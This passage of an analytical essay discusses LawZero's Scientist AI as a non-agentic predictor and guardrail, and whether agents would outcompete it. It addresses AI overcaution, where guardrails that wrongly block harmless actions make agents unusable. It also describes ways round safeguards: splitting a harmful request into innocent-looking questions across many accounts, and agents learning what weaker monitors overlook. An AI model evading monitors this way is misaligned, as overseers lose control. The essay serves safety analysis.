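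A developer could instead keep the network on its own computers and let customers send questions. Customers couldn't remove the guardrail, but they could still run the loop by asking what each of 1,000 plans would lead to and carrying out the best one. A good guardrail would block predictions of how well a forged safety report would work, since releasing them makes the forgery more likely. A customer might then ask several innocent-looking questions, such as how officials have reacted to past reports of faulty brakes. The developer could look for such patterns in a customer's history and limit how many questions each customer may ask. A customer who opened many accounts could avoid both measures unless the developer verified identities.

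Private hosting also doesn't restrain the developer, who can run the predictor without a guardrail at any time and has a better chance than any customer of using it to gain power. The guardrail's list of harms could include the concentration of power in a single actor, but that would protect the public only if the developer couldn't remove it from the list.

So no single organisation should be able to run a very capable predictor without the guardrail. The developer could run the computers while an independent body kept the list of harms. Any change to the guardrail could require the consent of both and be recorded for outside auditors to read. Governments might demand a say as well. This arrangement would make the system slower to correct, and the parties would have to agree on what counts as harm. It would also do nothing about a rival predictor elsewhere. In 2012, Karnofsky's answer to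 that problem was to use security to stop people from launching unsafe agents, since someone reckless enough to launch one would probably ignore safety research.

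## Would a system that only predicts be useful enough to build?

A safe predictor will do little good if companies build agents instead because agents are more useful. Gwern's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect this. Agents earn more money because they act without waiting for people. They also become more intelligent because they can choose their own data, experiments and computation. If only the first claim is true, governments or customers could pay for a slower and safer system. If the second is true as well, a predictor might be too weak to supervise the agents around it.

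### Waiting for people

Suppose a laboratory is looking for a battery fluid that doesn't catch fire. A program proposes a mixture and a robot tests it, taking eight hours in total. A scientist then takes another eight hours to review the result and approve the next test. Without her, the laboratory would work twice as fast. If better software and robots cut their share to 48 minutes, her review would take up 91% of each round, and removing her would make the work 11 times as fast. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, the step you can't speed up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. Gwern applies this rule to human oversight.

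People can also make the result worse. Gwern describes "advanced chess", in which human players use chess programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the programs to catch blunders. By about 2007, players increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

The first claim has held up well as a forecast of what companies would build. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI companies are trying to make their systems into agents because users want this and it makes business sense. Gwern acknowledged that regulation and fear of rare disasters might slow the shift to agents. The unauthorised attacks by AI agents in 2026 gave companies a reason for such fear, but the companies have so far responded mainly by trying to make agents safer.

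The advantage of removing people is much smaller when the work itself is slow. If each battery test takes six weeks of charging and discharging, a one-day review adds only about 2% to the time. Many medical trials and building projects are like this. An agent gains the most where a computer can both take the action and observe the result, as in trading or programming.

LawZero's design also removes most of the waiting, because the guardrail, rather than a person, checks each action. But the laboratory would then be using an agent built around the predictor. Yoshua Bengio told 80,000 Hours that LawZero's next step after the guardrail is an "agentic Scientist AI", and that he could have explained this better when he emphasised systems without agency. So he largely accepts Gwern's first claim. LawZero's commercial prospects then depend on whether an agent with a disinterested predictor inside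 it can compete with one trained by reward.

### Choosing what to learn from

Suppose the battery fluid becomes flammable when the share of some additive passes a certain level, which could be anywhere between 0% and 100%. A laboratory that fixes its list of tests in advance needs 99 tests, one at each whole percentage, to locate that level to within one point. If it instead chooses each test after seeing the last result, it can start at 50% and halve the range every time, which takes only seven tests. Locating the level to within a tenth of a point takes 999 tests with a fixed list and ten with halving.

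This is the basis of Gwern's second claim. A fixed dataset contains many examples that the system already predicts well and few that would correct it. Records of human work also contain little evidence of what the worst mistakes would lead to, because experts avoid making them. Gwern's best-known example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, partly because it explored positions that had never appeared in human games.

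However, the halving method doesn't require the predictor to act. Bengio treats making the best prediction from the available data and deciding which new data to collect as separate problems. Ordinary code can solve the second by using the predictor's forecasts of each experiment's result to calculate the expected information gain, which is how much the result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right.

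Suppose the laboratory thinks its batteries fail because of either an impurity or heat, and gives each theory a probability of 50%. The uncertainty of a yes-or-no result with probability *p*, in bits, is

H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

The expected information gain is how uncertain the laboratory is about the result, minus how uncertain it would be, on average, if it knew which theory was true.

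| Experiment | Chance of failure if the cause is an impurity | Chance of failure if the cause is heat | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the old test | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| Purify the fluid and test again | 10% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| Overheat a full-size battery | 1% | 99% | 0.92 bits |

Each experiment has a 50% chance of failing, but the first would reveal nothing about the cause. The code would rank the third highest. If the predictor estimated that overheating the battery had a 4% chance of injuring someone, the guardrail would block that experiment and the code would select the second. The aim of learning more is written in the code, and the predictor only answers questions.

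The weak point of this method is confident error. If the predictor wrongly gives a flammable mixture a 0.1% chance of catching fire, the code will calculate that testing it would yield almost no information and skip the test, so the laboratory won't collect the data that would correct the error. The laboratory could reserve some of its tests for mixtures chosen at random, though this would slow its work somewhat. It would also have to retrain the predictor on the results. Bengio expects to borrow other researchers' methods for "continual learning", which aim to add new knowledge to a network as it arrives.

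Gwern uses "agency" broadly enough to include a network's choice of which parts of its input to examine and how long to compute. A predictor can make these choices without any stake in the outcome, because they are part of the search for an answer. They also affect its accuracy. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a predictor given a fixed description of a complicated situation may get a lot of irrelevant information and still lack the evidence it needs. LawZero's scaffold could fetch more documents when the first ones leave the predictor uncertain.

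Practical skill is harder to get this way. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, recalled that a year or two earlier, language models knew a great deal but struggled to use a web page, and needed a lot of extra training to become useful. Bengio replied that the Scientist AI could learn from records of what any agent did and what happened next. It could then estimate which actions would achieve a goal, without being rewarded for achieving it.

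This would work in principle, but some agent would have to produce the records first. AlphaGo's later games existed only because a strong player had played them. If LawZero relied on records from other companies' agents, it would learn most about situations those agents had already reached, and the companies might keep their best records private. LawZero could generate its own records with agents built around its predictor, but its progress would depend on how good those agents were.

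The measured benefit of reward varies with the task. Reward raised accuracy by only about 3% in the study of decision-making models described earlier, but its benefit in Go was very large. Both results fit the idea that reward helps most when a system has to find good sequences of actions that few people have recorded, and less when it only has to judge a case. If so, a predictor could do without reward more easily than an agent could.

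### Does an agent already contain a predictor?

Gwern also offers what he calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose to only answer questions, so given enough data it should match any tool, and it can do better whenever action helps. This is a claim about what is possible, but in practice training a network to act can damage its predictions.

*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared language models from the Llama 2 and OLMo families before and after their developers trained them on human preferences. The later versions were worse at predicting the next word in web pages, scientific papers and news. They were even worse than the earlier versions on conversations with chat assistants, which resemble the text they had been trained to produce. Further training on the same kinds of text didn't close the gap.

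Li and colleagues suggest that a system writing a long answer benefits from making its own future text predictable. When models trained on preferences continued their own writing, they gave the most likely next word an average probability of nearly 90%, compared with well below 70% for the original models. They also repeated whole phrases across many answers to the same question. The researchers argue that a network with limited capacity must trade off planning its own text against representing everything that other people might write. They propose combining a separate predictor and agent in one system, much as LawZero does.

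The experiments are weak evidence about the Scientist AI because they used old models and because predicting people's words is a different task from estimating what is true. But they do show that an agent made from a good predictor can lose some of the predictor's ability.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that if an agent can pursue goals made up of several steps, anyone who can observe its choices could work out how its environment behaves. The method is to offer the agent two incompatible goals and record which one it pursues. A competent agent picks the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices reveal the probabilities it relies on.

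Suppose an agent can achieve goals with up to *n* steps, with a success rate at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. If an action leads to some result with probability *P*, the estimate recovered from the agent's choices is wrong by at most

√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent completes 51-step tasks at 80% of the best possible rate, the estimate for an event with a true probability of 50% can be off by at most 11 percentage points. For 5,001-step tasks, the maximum error falls to about one point. The theorem assumes that the agent can see the full state of an environment whose rules don't change. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less tidy settings. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action, and such an agent's choices may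 reveal nothing about these probabilities.

The theorem shows that a company can't build a capable long-term agent without also developing accurate prediction, but not that a good predictor must contain an agent. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) notes that a weather simulator can predict well without planning anything. It adds that acting well also requires exploration, a specified reward and search, all of which LawZero would put outside the predictor.

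The formula also suggests a reason to train a predictor separately. If an event has a true probability of 0.1%, the 51-step agent can misjudge that probability by up to 0.7 percentage points, or seven times its true value. An agent can succeed at most of its goals while being badly wrong about rare events, but a guardrail has to estimate the probability of rare disasters accurately.

### Forecasts and hypotheses

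Some customers only want a probability. An insurer pricing flood cover doesn't need an AI that builds flood defences. Current language models left plenty of room for improvement in the forecasting tests described earlier. A new system would have to beat the human crowd to earn much where a market already exists. It might be more valuable for questions that nobody bets on, such as whether a certain bridge will need repairs within five years.

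LawZero's design is particularly well suited to generating scientific hypotheses. When LawZero (2025) announced a grant from the Gates Foundation, it said that the Scientist AI would generate trustworthy hypotheses and help with scientific research and drug discovery. Suppose ten of 1,000 possible battery fluids would work, and the predictor ranks eight of those ten among its first 100. A laboratory that tests those 100 finds a working fluid about once every 12 tests, instead of once every 100 if it picks at random. Some wrong rankings do little harm, because the laboratory tests each fluid before anyone uses it. The tests also take long enough that having people approve them first adds little delay.

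Neither use requires a disinterested predictor. A company might do just as well with a narrow model trained on chemistry, or with a reward-trained agent whose suggestions it tests in the laboratory. The strongest commercial reason to build a predictor without goals is to check things that people can't check themselves.

### Watching other companies' agents

When Bengio launched LawZero in 2025, he said a guardrail AI must be "at least as smart as the AI agent" it monitors, according to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*. A less capable monitor might fail to predict an action's effects, and the agent could search for actions that the monitor misjudges.

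He was less strict in the 80,000 Hours interview, when he said a guardrail needs less computing power than an agent because it specialises in predicting harm. The two statements are compatible if the guardrail only has to understand the actions it judges as well as the agent does. Recognising that a command will delete a hospital's records takes much less skill than writing the hospital's software. But to find a deliberate flaw hidden in thousands of lines of code, the guardrail may need to understand programming as well as the agent that wrote the code.

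Even a weaker monitor can help if it makes different mistakes. Wiblin said that Anthropic had decided to use its Mythos model to monitor Mythos because other models were less capable. He found this contradictory, since a company that doesn't trust a model has little reason to trust it to judge itself. Suppose Mythos, as a monitor, misses ten of every 100 harmful actions. Another copy of Mythos would probably miss most of the same ten. A weaker monitor that misses 40% of harmful actions, but for unrelated reasons, would catch about six of those ten. This advantage would shrink if the agent learned what the weaker monitor overlooks, which is why Bengio wants a capable monitor in the long run.

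Wiblin estimated that a company would need about twice as much computing power, because it would have to train a Scientist AI as well as its agent. Bengio called this "roughly right", but said that using a second large language model as a monitor takes as much extra computing power, and that the company can't trust that monitor.

Running the monitor costs money too. If the scaffold draws ten explanations, each containing five statements, the predictor evaluates 50 statements and then the question once in light of each explanation, so one safety check requires 60 evaluations. Companies could reserve such checks for risky actions, and they already pay a similar cost for models that reason at length before they answer.

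### The price of refusing

A cautious guardrail will also block actions that would have done no harm. If it wrongly blocks one harmless action in 100, an agent will finish a 100-step task without interruption only 37% of the time. If it blocks one in 1,000, the figure rises to 90%. An error rate that looks low for a chatbot could make an agent almost unusable on long tasks.

Wiblin suggested that the Scientist AI might say "I don't know" all the time in fields such as psychology, where few facts are established. Bengio replied that it would give a probability far from 0% and 100%, along with an estimate of how much to trust that figure, and that we should want this for serious safety questions. He is right about questions such as whether a new virus could escape from a laboratory. But if an equally cautious guardrail blocks an office agent's ordinary emails, the agent's owner will probably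 raise the risk threshold or switch the guardrail off.

So the guardrail needs to approve harmless actions reliably as well as block dangerous ones. Customers would accept refusals most easily where mistakes are serious. Wiblin suggested banks and the military as early customers, since current agents aren't reliable enough for much of their work, and Bengio agreed that such a market was the likely place to start. A bank might accept a system that refers one payment in 200 to an employee, because it already has employees who review payments.

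### What LawZero has to work with

LawZero started with US$30 million and more than a dozen researchers, according to TRT World. After the Gates Foundation's grant, its total funding was above US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million from Canada and Germany. Canada is contributing C$150 million and Germany €100 million, according to TVN24's *Wspólny projekt Kanady i Niemiec*. The C$300 million is a maximum, although some news reports described the full amount as secured.

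LawZero plans to use the money to hire more researchers, open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. The money should be enough to test the idea properly, but it isn't enough to compete with the largest AI companies. Bengio says training a full-scale model from scratch would cost billions. He plans to produce evidence with smaller models and then persuade companies, governments or donors to pay for a large one.

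He argues that this step will be manageable because the Scientist AI can use the same neural network architectures, raw data and training techniques as today's models. Only the training objective and the presentation of the data would change. Any improvements companies make to memory or efficiency would also help LawZero, and he doesn't expect training to cost significantly more.

He even expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained with the same resources, because it would have to break its reasoning into statements that fit together and would look for causes that stay the same when circumstances change. If people start using a new type of battery, for example, the laws of chemistry still apply, so a system that has learned them should adapt better than one that has learned only which batteries used to fail.

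These are reasonable predictions, but LawZero hasn't demonstrated a Scientist AI at the scale of the leading models. Changing the objective could have drawbacks that appear only in practice. The network has more to learn than an ordinary language model, and LawZero has to train the Explainer too. A method that works in a small model can also become unstable or too expensive in a large one.

### Too slow, too expensive or unnecessary?

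Wiblin summarised why most technical safety researchers have chosen to improve existing models instead. Suppose current methods carry a 50% risk of disaster and fixing their worst faults would reduce it to 10%. Those fixes would remove 40 percentage points of risk, and a perfect alternative could then remove only the remaining 10. Researchers with little time might sensibly start with the fixes.

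Bengio answered that both kinds of work should go ahead, and that his would cost a fraction of what companies spend. This is persuasive as long as the two don't compete for the same few people. The comparison also assumes that the fixes will work. If they reduced the risk only from 50% to 40%, most of the possible benefit would have to come from something else. Bengio doubts that they will keep working as agents get better at recognising tests, though he acknowledges that they aren't certain to fail.

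Wiblin also asked why companies weren't investing heavily in the Scientist AI if it would be more capable as well as safer. Bengio gave two reasons: he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and competition keeps companies focused on small improvements to the method they already use. The first reason has been weaker since LawZero published its safety argument in July 2026. The second is plausible, because a company that moved a fifth of its staff to an unproven method could fall behind its rivals. But companies might also have considered the idea and decided it wouldn't work, and we can't tell from their lack of investment which explanation is right.

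Time may be the most serious problem. Bengio said that the agentic version, which would answer Gwern's commercial argument, might take "more years than months". LawZero therefore wants to release a rough guardrail before it has the mathematical guarantees. Bengio hopes this will reduce the risks enough to gain time for the full design. Wiblin worried that companies moving this fast might ignore even good results. Bengio proposed making the evidence strong enough to get their attention, and encouraging public pressure, legal liability, and a coalition of countries that could fund a large model themselves.

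LawZero plans to compare a small Scientist AI with an ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same data. Measuring capability will be awkward, because Bengio's team found that most openly available models lose points on standard tests after a little extra training of any kind. Their developers had probably tuned them to those tests. New tests would avoid this problem. To measure usefulness, they should include long practical tasks as well as questions, and count every task the guardrail wrongly stops as a failure.
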